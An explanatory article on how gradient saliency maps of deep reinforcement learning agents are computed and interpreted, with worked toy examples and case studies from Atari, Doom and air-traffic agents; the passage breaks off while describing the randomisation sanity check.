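# Gradient saliency maps for deep reinforcement learning agents: how they are computed, thresholded and tested

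## What a gradient saliency map of an agent is

A gradient saliency map is an image in which the brightness of each pixel shows how strongly one output of a neural network would respond to a very small change in the corresponding input pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced such maps for networks that classify photographs. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew them for an agent that plays Atari games. An agent here is a program trained by deep reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward.

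Researchers use saliency maps to study what in the picture an agent's moves depend on, since its score shows only whether it plays well. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they typically draw the maps for a single agent in a handful of situations, then inspect them by eye and infer the agent's strategy. Some papers, including *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), call gradient saliency "Jacobian saliency", after the mathematical term for a table of first derivatives.

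### From pixels to actions

An agent receives an observation, takes an action, collects a reward (often zero) and receives the next observation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions of three functions that describe what the agent has learned. The policy π turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. The value function V(x) estimates the total future reward from observation x if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value Q(x, a) estimates the same total if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy.

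Many conventions for agents that work from images go back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which trained one network design on seven Atari 2600 games. The console's frames are 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in 128 colours. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and, because their software required square inputs, cropped it to 84 by 84 around the playing area. They then stacked the last four processed frames, so the network received 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a single frame doesn't show velocity, but the network can infer movement from several. For example, one frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going.

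The block of numbers first enters convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each place. Mnih and colleagues used two such layers, the first with 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels and the second with 32 filters of 4 by 4, followed by a layer of 256 units that combines the responses from the whole image. Each of these three layers is followed by a rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer outputs one Q-value for each legal action, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game.

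*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another common design, the actor-critic network, which ends in two branches called heads. The policy head (the actor) computes a raw score, or logit, for each action, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The value head (the critic) outputs a single number, V(x). The two heads share all the layers below them, called the encoder. The gradients for a policy map and a value map therefore pass through the same filters, and their paths differ only near the output.

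Besides Atari, many studies use Procgen, a set of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to test whether agents cope with levels they have not seen before. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few. Every game produces colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, and accepts 15 actions. Cobbe and colleagues left out frame stacking because they found it made little difference to performance, so their standard agent works from one still image at a time. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both formats unchanged, and Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, describe them as conventions that became fixed without anyone testing the choice of resolution.

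### Computing the map

Let f(x) be one number that the network computes from the observation x, and let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i. The map assigns to that pixel the value

Mᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|,

the absolute value of the derivative of f with respect to xᵢ, taken at the observation that the agent actually received. The derivative is the ratio of the change in f to the change in xᵢ as the latter shrinks towards zero.

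Simonyan and colleagues motivated this with a linear classifier, S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image and S is the score for some class. The size of each weight in w measures how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the derivatives of S with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues noted that Baehrens and others had used a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers in 2010.

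To compute a map for an agent, a program first runs a forward pass on the observation and stores what every unit in the network computes. Someone then has to choose f, because the network has many outputs and a derivative map describes only one number at a time. It may be V(x), the logit of the chosen action, or a Q-value, as in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Different choices can give quite different maps of the same agent at the same moment. Simonyan and colleagues used raw class scores because the probability of a class also rises when the scores of other classes fall. Action probabilities behave the same way, so a map of the probability of "left" mixes pixels that favour left with pixels that count against right.

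Choosing what to differentiate is harder for robots, because their action is usually a list of continuous quantities with no single score attached. *STAR* (2026), a study of robot policies, projects the action vector onto its own direction and holds that direction fixed during differentiation. The resulting number grows when the action gets larger in that direction, and its gradient shows which pixels support the action.

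The program then runs a backward pass. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input. In training, the program computes derivatives with respect to the network's weights and uses them to adjust the weights. For a saliency map, it leaves the weights unchanged and computes derivatives with respect to the pixels. At each rectifier, the derivative passes through if the unit was active in the forward pass and becomes zero if the unit output zero. These maps take little computation because one backward pass yields all 28,224 derivatives for an Atari agent.

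Each screen position still has several derivatives, which must be combined into one number to draw a single picture. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute derivative among the red, green and blue channels, while others sum the squares. There is less agreement about how to combine stacked frames. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, usually show only the map for the newest frame. This is easy to read but leaves out the influence of the older frames, which carry the information about motion. Averaging the signed derivatives over all four frames can also hide that influence, because an output that depends on how far a ball has moved may well respond positively to a pixel in one frame and negatively to the same pixel in another, so the two derivatives cancel. Taking absolute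 values before combining the frames avoids this.

Finally, the researcher enlarges the map to the size of the screen and lays it over the frame. Wang and colleagues tinted the salient areas red, and Rosynski and colleagues blended the map and frame at 50% opacity. In the Atari format, each input pixel represents nearly four pixels of the original screen, so fine detail in the overlay comes from interpolation. Derivatives have no natural unit, so the researcher must also choose which value to show at full brightness, or what threshold to use if the map is to become a mask.

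Simonyan and colleagues tested the original maps by using them to place boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, expecting the most influential pixels to lie on the object. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but the winner had trained for localisation, while their own network had learned from class labels alone. The maps therefore do carry information about where objects are. The test is hard to apply to agents because, although an annotator can draw a box around an object, nobody can mark in advance the pixels on which a trained network's decision to move left depends.

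### Sensitivity and contribution

A toy case shows what the derivative measures. Take an agent whose whole view consists of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), with the value function

V = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂).

x₁ could represent the place where a prize appears, and x₂ the place where a hazard appears. A real value head can output negative numbers, but the rectifiers beneath it behave just as in this example.

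At the observation (1, 0.5), the value V is 1.5 and its gradient is (2, −1). Darkening x₁ by 0.01 lowers V by 0.02, and brightening x₂ by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01. The saliency map shows the absolute values, 2 and 1, which rank the pixels correctly by local influence but do not show that brightening x₂ lowers V. For that reason, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left this kind of map out of their comparison of methods in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

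At (0.2, 0.6), 2x₁ − x₂ is −0.2, so V and both its derivatives are zero, and the map is entirely black. Yet raising x₁ from 0.2 to 0.4 lifts V from 0 to 0.2. The derivative at 0.2 misses this because V stays at zero until x₁ reaches 0.3, and a derivative reflects only how the function behaves very close to the point where it is taken. This is usually called saturation. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that where a function is locally flat, a feature that can change the output substantially may still receive a gradient near zero. A deep network has thousands of rectifiers, so usually only some of the paths from a pixel to the output are inactive at any one time. Even so, a dark region in a map is weak evidence that the region is irrelevant.

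The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when a pixel changes very slightly. Contribution is a different quantity, the amount of the output that is due to the pixel's current value, and measuring it requires comparing that value with a baseline, such as black. Ancona and colleagues make the same distinction between local attribution, which describes the effect of infinitesimal changes around the actual input, and global attribution, which describes the effect of a feature relative to a baseline.

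At (1, 0.5), blacking out x₁ lowers V from 1.5 to 0, so by this measure x₁ contributes 1.5. Blacking out x₂ raises V to 2, so x₂ contributes −0.5. The sensitivities were 2 and −1. The two contributions add up to 1, not 1.5, because V cannot fall below 0 when x₁ is blacked out. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from the black image to the real one and multiplies it by the change in each pixel. It gives contributions of 2 and −0.5, which do add up to 1.5. Both answers are defensible under different assumptions. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should state theirs.

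Saliency values do not divide the output among the inputs. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) shows that in the squared version of the map, the values add up to the squared length of the gradient. In the toy case that sum is 4 + 1 = 5, which has no direct relation to the output of 1.5. Saliency can even rank inputs in the opposite order from their contributions to the output. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, gives the example of sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point (0, 0). The cosine contributes the entire output of 1 but has a derivative of 0 there, while the sine contributes nothing and has a derivative of 1.

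Saliency maps are also easy to misread in games with dark backgrounds. At (1, 0) the second pixel is already black, so blacking it out changes nothing. The map is still bright there because the derivative is −1, which correctly indicates that a hazard appearing at that spot would lower the value. But an observer who sees a bright patch over empty space may look for an object that the agent has supposedly noticed.

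The word "attention" is also misleading here. Wang and colleagues wrote that part of their network "pays attention to the road", and Trumpp and colleagues still speak of the policy's visual attention. A driver who attends to the road takes in less of everything else, but a convolutional network of the kind described above processes every pixel at every step. At (0.2, 0.6), the toy agent uses both pixels to compute zero, yet the map is black. Some networks contain a component named attention, which computes weights for different parts of the input, but those weights are not derivatives, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* lists maps made from them as a separate type. *STAR* more precisely describes brighter pixels as having a stronger local influence on the predicted action.

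Each derivative in a saliency map describes a change to one pixel with all the others held fixed, but when a ball moves, some pixels darken and others brighten together. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) also object, in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to make it unrealistic. A large derivative on the ball's pixels therefore does not establish how the agent would act if the ball were somewhere else.

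### Variants of the map

Several methods modify the gradient or replace it. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps, which smooths out rapid fluctuations in the derivative. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the usual settings as about 50 copies, with noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by also setting negative gradients to zero at each rectifier. The resulting map usually looks cleaner but is no longer the derivative of the output.

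Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last one. It averages the gradient over each filter's response map, sums the maps weighted by these averages, and sets negative values to zero. The response maps are smaller than the image, so the result is enlarged to match it and marks regions rather than individual pixels.

Layer-wise relevance propagation aims to measure how much each pixel contributed to the output. It starts with the output value and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it passed forward, so that the total stays roughly constant down to the pixels.

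Perturbation saliency measures how the output changes when part of the input is altered, so it needs no derivatives. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this for an image classifier by covering parts of a photograph. Greydanus and colleagues adapted the method to Atari agents, but blurred a small area around each location because a solid patch would add new edges to the image. Their score for a location is half the squared change in the logits or, for the value head, in V. They computed it at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 image, which takes about 256 extra forward passes per frame, while the gradient takes one backward pass. Because the perturbation is finite, it can reveal an effect where the gradient is zero. At (0.2, 0.6), where the toy agent's gradient map is blank, blacking out x₂ raises V from 0 to 0.4.

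## Enduro: separate maps for the value and the action

Enduro is an Atari driving game in which the player overtakes other cars on a road that runs to the horizon. Wang and colleagues built an agent whose network had one branch for judging how good the situation was and another for choosing the action, so they could draw a separate map for each as the agent played.

### The dueling network

An ordinary Q-network has to learn the value of every action in every state. Wang and colleagues argued that this is unnecessary in states where the choice of action makes little difference. In Enduro, for instance, moving left or right matters only when a collision is close. Their design, the dueling network, splits after three convolutional layers into two streams, each with its own layer of 512 units. The value stream outputs a single number, V(x). The advantage stream outputs a number A(x, a) for each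 action (there are nine in Enduro), which expresses how good that action is relative to the others. The network then combines the streams into Q-values:

Q(x, a) = V(x) + A(x, a) − (1/n) Σ_b A(x, b),

where n is the number of actions and the sum runs over all of them. Without the last term the split would be arbitrary, because the network could add 10 to V and take 10 from every advantage without changing any Q-value. Wang and colleagues report that the version without it performed poorly. Subtracting the mean advantage removes this freedom from V and does not change which action has the highest Q-value.

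The subtraction also makes V(x) equal the mean Q-value over the nine actions, because the advantages cancel when both sides of the formula are averaged. An ordinary value function weights the actions by the agent's own policy, but this V weights them all equally, including ones the agent would never take. A pixel that makes one bad move much worse can therefore be bright in the value map.

### The two maps

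For the value map, Wang and colleagues computed |∇ₓV(x)|, the absolute derivative of V with respect to each input pixel. For the advantage map, they computed |∇ₓA(x, a*)|, where a* is the action with the highest advantage in that frame. They showed both maps at two moments of a game. When the road ahead was clear, the value map highlighted the score and the road, particularly the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage map showed little. When a car was immediately in front, the advantage map highlighted it.

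Wang and colleagues concluded that the value stream had learned to attend to the road, and the advantage stream to attend only when cars were immediately in front, to avoid collisions. This matches the reasoning behind the design, since a distant car affects future reward but does not yet require a particular action.

Wang and colleagues also provided saliency videos of the agent playing, in addition to the two selected moments. They did not change the game or the image to test whether the two outputs responded as the maps suggested. *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a survey of claims based on saliency maps, lists this one as an explanation of behaviour with no experiment to evaluate it. Wang and colleagues' other experiments measure performance. The dueling agent scored 2,258 on Enduro, compared with 1,212 for Double DQN, the strongest earlier agent in the comparison, and 861 for a human player.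 In a small maze where the true Q-values could be calculated, the dueling network's lead over an ordinary network grew as redundant actions were added. These results support the design but are not evidence about which pixels each stream depends on.

The advantage maps are also hard to interpret because the action used to compute them can change from one frame to the next. A reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference to which Wang and colleagues submitted the paper, asked which action the advantage half of the video referred to. According to the formula, it is whichever action has the highest advantage in that frame. A sudden change in the map may therefore mean that a car has appeared, or only that the program is now differentiating the output for another action.

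Wang and colleagues also differentiated the advantage before subtracting the mean. If the advantage stream adds the same quantity c(x) to all nine advantages, the subtraction removes it, so the Q-values and the agent's moves stay the same, but the map includes the gradient of c(x). Training does not penalise c(x), because the training error depends only on the Q-values. Some of what the advantage map shows may therefore have no effect on how the agent plays. Differentiating A(x, a*) minus the mean advantage would avoid this problem.

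A dark advantage map doesn't necessarily mean that the choice of action is unimportant, because the map shows how sensitive the difference between actions is to the image, rather than how large that difference is. Conversely, the map can be bright when the choice is unimportant at that moment. This happens when two actions have equal Q-values but a tiny change to the image would favour one of them.

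The bright score display is the least expected feature in the value map, and Wang and colleagues did not explain it. According to a later study of Enduro quoted in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, an agent that has reached its target for the day earns no reward until the next day starts. The display may be bright because it shows the agent's progress, which could help to predict future reward. Changing only the digits would show whether V depends on them.

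### What each output can answer

Wang and colleagues chose V and the advantage, but they could have differentiated several other outputs. A small invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an agent can steer left or right and sees two pixels. The brightness h shows how much open road there is at the horizon, and c shows how close a car is on the right. The network gives the two actions the scores

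left: 6h + 5c,  right: 6h − 5c.

An open road raises both scores equally, while a car on the right favours steering left. The scores can be read as Q-values or as the logits of a policy. The table gives the saliency map for each possible output, with no car (c = 0) and with a car at c = 0.46. A policy with these logits gives both actions equal probability in the first case and steers left with probability 0.99 in the second.

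| Output differentiated | Map (h, c) with no car | Map (h, c) with a car | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, as the mean Q-value | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | Why is this state good? |
| Q-value or logit of "left" | (6, 5) | (6, 5) | Why this action? |
| Advantage of "left", mean subtracted | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | Why this action over the average one? |
| Score of "left" minus score of "right" | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | Why this action over that one? |
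| Probability of "left" | (0, 2.5) | (0, 0.1) | Why this action over the others? |
| Log-probability of "left" | (0, 5) | (0, 0.1) | Why this action over the others? |

The map of the chosen action's Q-value is brightest at the horizon, although the horizon has no influence on the decision. A Q-value is the sum of the state's value and the action's advantage, and the state's value dominates where the choice of action matters little. The map therefore shows why the agent expects a high reward after steering left, which is a narrower question than why it steers left. Maps of logits have a similar weakness, because they can highlight a pixel that raises all the logits equally and so leaves the policy unchanged.

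Wang and Wang's paper on image classifiers, *Why Not Other Classes?*, distinguishes the question "why this class?" from "why this class, but not others?", because features important for one class may be important for others too. An agent that chooses an action always prefers it to the alternatives, so the second question is usually the relevant one. Subtracting one action's score from another's addresses it directly, since everything the two actions share cancels out.

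### Why a confident agent has a faint map

The last two rows of the table behave differently from the rest: they fade when the car appears, although the car is the reason for steering left. This follows from the softmax function. Write z_a for the logit of action a. The policy is

π(a|x) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b),

and taking the logarithm gives

log π(a|x) = z_a − log Σ_b exp(z_b).

The derivative of the last term is Σ_b exp(z_b) ∇z_b divided by Σ_b exp(z_b). Each exponential divided by that sum is just the probability of the action, so

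∇ log π(a|x) = ∇z_a − Σ_b π(b|x) ∇z_b.

The gradient of the log-probability is therefore the gradient of a's logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. Any part that all the logits share appears in both terms and cancels, which is why the horizon is missing from the last two rows. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the same relation for classifiers.

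With only two actions, a and b, the probability of b is 1 − π(a|x). Substituting this gives

∇ log π(a|x) = ∇z_a − π(a|x) ∇z_a − (1 − π(a|x)) ∇z_b
= (1 − π(a|x)) (∇z_a − ∇z_b).

The first bracket depends only on how confident the agent is, and the second compares the two actions. The first bracket is 0.5 when π(a|x) = 0.5 and 0.01 when π(a|x) = 0.99, so if the logit gradients stay the same, the map is fifty times fainter for the confident agent. In the driving example, the car's pixel drops from 5 to 0.1. The policy still depends on the car, but a small change in c can hardly raise a probability that is already close to 1. This is the same saturation problem that a rectifier causes, but here the softmax causes it.

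With more than two actions, the same factor multiplies the difference between a's logit gradient and an average of the other actions' logit gradients, each weighted by that action's share of the remaining probability. A researcher who compares raw log-probability maps across frames may therefore mistake a change in confidence for a change in what the agent depends on. Scaling each map by one of its own high values removes the factor but also makes a faint map look as strong as any other.

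The gradient of the probability is π(a|x) times the gradient of the log-probability. For one action in one frame, π(a|x) is the same number at every pixel, so the two maps show the same pattern at different strengths. The strengths differ most for unlikely actions. At π(a|x) = 0.01, the two-action factor is 0.99 for the log-probability but about 0.01 for the probability. Lerma and Lucas tried both with Grad-CAM and, with few exceptions, found no noticeable difference between the pictures. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that Grad-CAM maps follow a similar rule before their negative values are removed, in which a probability map is a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen class's logit map and those of the other classes.

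### Logits or probabilities?

Simonyan and colleagues chose raw scores (logits), but Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, partly because training a classifier adjusts its probabilities, and partly because two networks with identical probabilities can have different logit gradients. They make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, because these methods may work better with logits. The plain gradient map is one of them, since it uses a single derivative at a single point.

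In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) tested how much the choice matters for classifiers. They repeated experiments by Wang and Wang, who subtract a weighted average of the other classes' gradients from the target's logit gradient. The result, the contrastive gradient, is the log-probability gradient without the factor 1 − π(a|x). Using nine trained networks, Eriksson and colleagues changed the pixels of test images slightly in the direction of each gradient. Following the plain logit gradient raised the target's logit, while following the contrastive gradient raised its probability and the network's accuracy.

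In another test, on photographs of birds, they used Grad-CAM to find the regions that favoured the second most likely species and blurred everything else. Before blurring, that species had on average 29% of the top two species' combined probability. Its share rose to 46% when the regions came from the logit map and to 76% when they came from the contrastive map. The regions that raise a score therefore often differ from those that decide between two close candidates. The experiments used classifiers, but a policy with a softmax over its actions has the same mathematical form.

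For an agent with discrete actions, the difference between two logits has advantages over both alternatives. It cancels what the two actions share, and its gradient does not shrink just because the agent is confident. But the researcher has to choose the second action or use Wang and Wang's weighted average of all the others.

Papers do not always make clear which output they used. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that attribution methods generally do not distinguish clearly between logits and probabilities, and that the results of gradient methods fluctuate considerably between the two. The same confusion occurs in work on agents. Trumpp and colleagues, who cite the Enduro maps as their model, take gradients of V and log π(a|x) but call the latter the "policy logit". As the derivation above shows, the logit is a different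 quantity from log π(a|x) and has a different map.

### Doom: value and policy maps of an actor-critic agent

Sobh and Darwish (2018), in *Robust Dual View Deep Agent*, applied the same pair of maps to agents that play the first-person shooter Doom. Their agents were actor-critic networks, so the maps were of the value head and the policy head. They compared an ordinary agent, which received each frame at 84 by 84 pixels, with a dual-view agent, which received two 42 by 42 images: a low-resolution version of the whole frame (the generic view) and a high-resolution crop of its centre.

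In one task the agent had to shoot a monster across a room. Both the value map and the policy map were bright around the monster, and in the dual-view agent the centre-view map was strongly concentrated on it. In the other, the agent had to collect medical kits to survive on a floor covered in acid. One of the ordinary agent's maps highlighted the lower left of the frame, where there were kits and no wall. Sobh and Darwish concluded that the agents had learned to attend to "reasonable regions" without being explicitly trained to.

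The policy map is described as the absolute Jacobian of the policy, but the action it belongs to is not specified. That Jacobian has one row of derivatives per action, so producing a single map requires selecting a row or combining them. Summing the signed derivatives would give a blank map, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their derivatives therefore add up to zero at every pixel. Taking absolute values first avoids this, but the map then shows which pixels affect any of the probabilities, not why the agent chose a particular action.

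Unlike Wang and colleagues, Sobh and Darwish also altered the agent's input, but to test robustness to sensor failure. They replaced one of the two views with black frames and measured how much of its normal score the agent kept, on a scale where 0% is the score of an untrained agent.

| Task | Centre view blacked out | Generic view blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting the monster | 60.6% | 41.7% |
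| Collecting medical kits | 72.8% | 20.0% |

The agent depended more on the generic view in both tasks. In the shooting task, the saliency maps would not have led one to expect this, because they concentrated strongly on the monster in the centre view. Black frames never appear in normal play, so part of the loss in performance may come from the unfamiliar input. The test also blacks out whole views, so it does not show whether the agent used the monster or the kits as the maps suggested.

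### Air traffic: the gradient of the highest Q-value

Researchers have since applied the method to agents that receive a short list of measurements instead of an image. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) studies an agent that controls industrial air compressors. It computes the absolute derivative of the policy's output with respect to each input, then averages it over many sampled states. Pressure and the short-term forecast typically had the highest averages. Averaging reduces the risk of relying on a few convenient states, but it hides any input that matters only in rare ones.

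Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, instead tracked the derivatives over a single simulated flight. Their agent steers an aircraft across a 40-by-40 nautical mile square, from the middle of the top edge to the middle of the bottom edge, with a circular no-fly zone of radius 5 miles in between. At each step the agent can turn 5 degrees left, turn 5 degrees right or keep its heading. It receives six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance to the target, its heading and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

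At every step, Mehmeti and colleagues computed the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to these six inputs, normalised it and drew the result as a bar chart. The gradient for the no-fly zone's coordinates peaked between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed the zone, and the gradient for the distance to the target was largest from step 200 to the end. They concluded that the agent shifts its priority from safety to reaching its goal.

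The gradient of the highest Q-value is poorly suited to explaining a turn. If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, that Q-value is also its estimate of the state's value. The gradient therefore helps explain why the situation is good or bad, as the value map did in Enduro. To explain why the aircraft turned left and not right, Mehmeti and colleagues would have needed the gradient of the difference between the Q-values for those two actions.

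A more serious difficulty is that the no-fly zone's centre is fixed at (20, 20), so the agent never experienced a zone anywhere else. The derivative for the zone's coordinates describes how the Q-value would change if the zone moved slightly, but training gave the network no examples of this. The agent can judge how near the zone is only from the aircraft's position. A large derivative for the zone's coordinates is therefore weak evidence that the agent was monitoring the zone.

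The bars are also hard to compare with one another because the inputs have different units. If the heading enters the network in degrees, converting it to radians would make its derivative about 57 times larger without changing the agent's behaviour. Pixels don't have this problem because they share one brightness scale. Mehmeti and colleagues describe their maps as a preliminary approach, and they did not move the zone or change any other input to test their interpretation of the flight.

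## Atari agents: gradients compared with blurring and with untrained networks

The interpretations of Enduro, Doom and the simulated flight all rest on the assumption that a gradient map reflects what the agent's output depends on. Between 2017 and 2022 several groups tested that assumption by comparing gradient maps with maps made by blurring, planting a cue whose importance they already knew, and checking whether a map changes when random weights replace the trained ones. Most of them worked with Atari agents, though the random-weights test comes from research on image classifiers.

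### Blurring instead of differentiating

Greydanus and colleagues developed their blurring method because they judged gradient maps, until then the main way to visualise such agents, to be of generally poor quality. Let I be the current frame and A a copy smoothed with a Gaussian blur. For each location the program builds a mask M, a soft round spot with values between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and mixes the two images pixel by pixel:

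I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · A.

The new frame is blurry around the chosen location and unchanged far away from it. If z_a is the logit of action a, the location's scores for the policy and for the value are

S_π = ½ Σ_a (z_a(I) − z_a(I′))²,

S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))².

Greydanus and colleagues used logits because these gave sharper maps than probabilities.

Greydanus and colleagues objected that following the raw gradient tends to make an image unrealistic, because the gradient need not point in a visually meaningful direction. The step from I to I′ always reduces the information about one small region. They noted that their score approximates the squared derivative along that step, up to a constant, and suggested that restricting the derivative to this direction makes their maps easier to interpret.

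The approximation also helps to explain why the two kinds of map look different. For a small change,

V(I′) − V(I) ≈ Σ_k g_k M_k (A_k − I_k),

where g_k is the derivative of V with respect to pixel k. Blurring hardly changes a uniform area, so A_k − I_k is close to zero there, and so is the score, unless the derivatives are enormous. A blur map therefore stays dark over empty background, where a gradient map may be bright because an object appearing there would matter. Some of the blur map's tidy appearance comes from the picture itself, since only places with visible detail can score highly.

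Greydanus and colleagues printed gradient and blurring maps side by side for an actor-critic agent, with the value map in red and the policy map in blue. They compared only the maps' appearance. They did not measure which map better predicts how the agent's output changes, and a map that is easy to read may still be wrong.

Blur maps also need careful reading, because the method blurs only the newest frame, while the agents' recurrent layer carries information from earlier ones. The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent in over 95% of games, yet as the ball approached, its map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing at the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explained that the ball's path is predictable, so the agent needs little information about it from any single frame. If so, the dark patch at the ball means that the agent could manage without seeing the ball in that frame, not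 that it ignored the ball altogether.

Later work found that a blur can add information as well as remove it. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained agents to control simulated robot arms from images, and found that some of them mistook the blurred spot for the target. The researchers replaced the blur with a patch from an image averaged over many frames, which roughly represents what the agent would expect to see there.

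### A planted cue and a test on students

Greydanus and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew what the map ought to show. They added a row of hint pixels to the top of each frame, with one pixel lit to indicate the most probable action of a strong "expert" agent. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's moves from these frames. Control agents were trained the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. Both groups reached or exceeded human scores within three million frames, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

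The blur maps differed clearly between the two groups in all three games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders), with the hint pixels standing out for the agents that had learned from them. This is stronger evidence than a plausible picture, because the researchers had planted the cue that the maps were meant to reveal. However, it covers only an easy case, with a single, very informative cue in a fixed place. Greydanus and colleagues also inferred the reliance on hints from the training set-up and do not report deleting the hints to confirm it. They used only blur maps, so the experiment does not show whether gradient maps would have done worse.

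They then showed 31 students at Oregon State University ordinary videos of the two kinds of Breakout agent, followed by the same videos with saliency maps. The students had to identify the agent with the more robust strategy, which was the control agent.

| Students' answer | Video alone | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-following agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
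| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. When asked what the hint-following agent mainly used, 67.7% of the students named the ball before they saw the maps, and the same percentage named the hint pixels afterwards. Every student saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for some of the improvement. The study shows that people can draw a correct conclusion from a correct map, but not how they would do with a misleading one, which would probably be just as persuasive.

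### Six gradient methods on Breakout and Seaquest

Rosynski and colleagues disagreed with this low opinion of gradients. They tried six methods: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM (the product of the previous two), and two new variants that apply the guided rule inside Grad-CAM. Their four agents were a dueling network, a recurrent version of it with attention, and actor-critic agents with and without a recurrent layer. They tested two of the agents on both Breakout and Seaquest, and the other two on Seaquest alone. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots fish, rescues divers and must surface for oxygen.

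They judged the maps by eye, looking for highlights on the objects that matter in the game. They called a highlight "stable" if it appeared in most frames of a video, and "not stable" if it appeared in every fourth or fifth frame at most. By this standard the plain gradient did badly, because its maps mixed noise with the important features. Guided backpropagation gave the best and most stable results. It picked out most objects in both games, including Seaquest's oxygen bar and rescued divers, which Grad-CAM missed.

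Rosynski and colleagues' best evidence that such maps are useful comes from debugging. One version of their recurrent dueling agent scored 3,000 to 3,500 points in Seaquest, so they had no reason to suspect a fault from its score. Guided maps of its two streams showed that the value stream's gradients were strong but chaotic, which they traced to two programming mistakes, a wrongly connected layer and an error in merging the streams. In another agent, the gradients from the output were zero. Maps of the individual layers showed that only the first three were learning, and the agent began to learn properly once the layers above them were replaced. In both cases the maps led to a fault that they could confirm by repairing the network. Plain gradients would also have revealed the second fault, because guided backpropagation cannot recover a signal that is zero at the output.

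The value maps of the actor-critic agents were visible, but the policy maps were so faint that Rosynski and colleagues had to multiply the Breakout ones by 250 to make them visible. They do not explain why. If they differentiated action probabilities, a confident policy would make the maps faint, because the gradient contains the factor 1 − π(a|x) derived for the driving example, which is close to zero when the policy is confident.

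### The randomisation test

Rosynski and colleagues' recommendation conflicts with a well-known result about image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing whether a saliency map changes when the network's weights are destroyed. The weights store everything the network has learned, so a map that is supposed to explain that learning should change.

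The test starts with a trained network, an image and the saliency map for that image. The researcher replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and computes the map again for the same image, then randomises the layer below as well, and so on down the network until no trained weights remain. Each new map is compared with the original. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures of similarity, including the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how closely the pixel rankings in two maps agree, and SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images. In a second version of the test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

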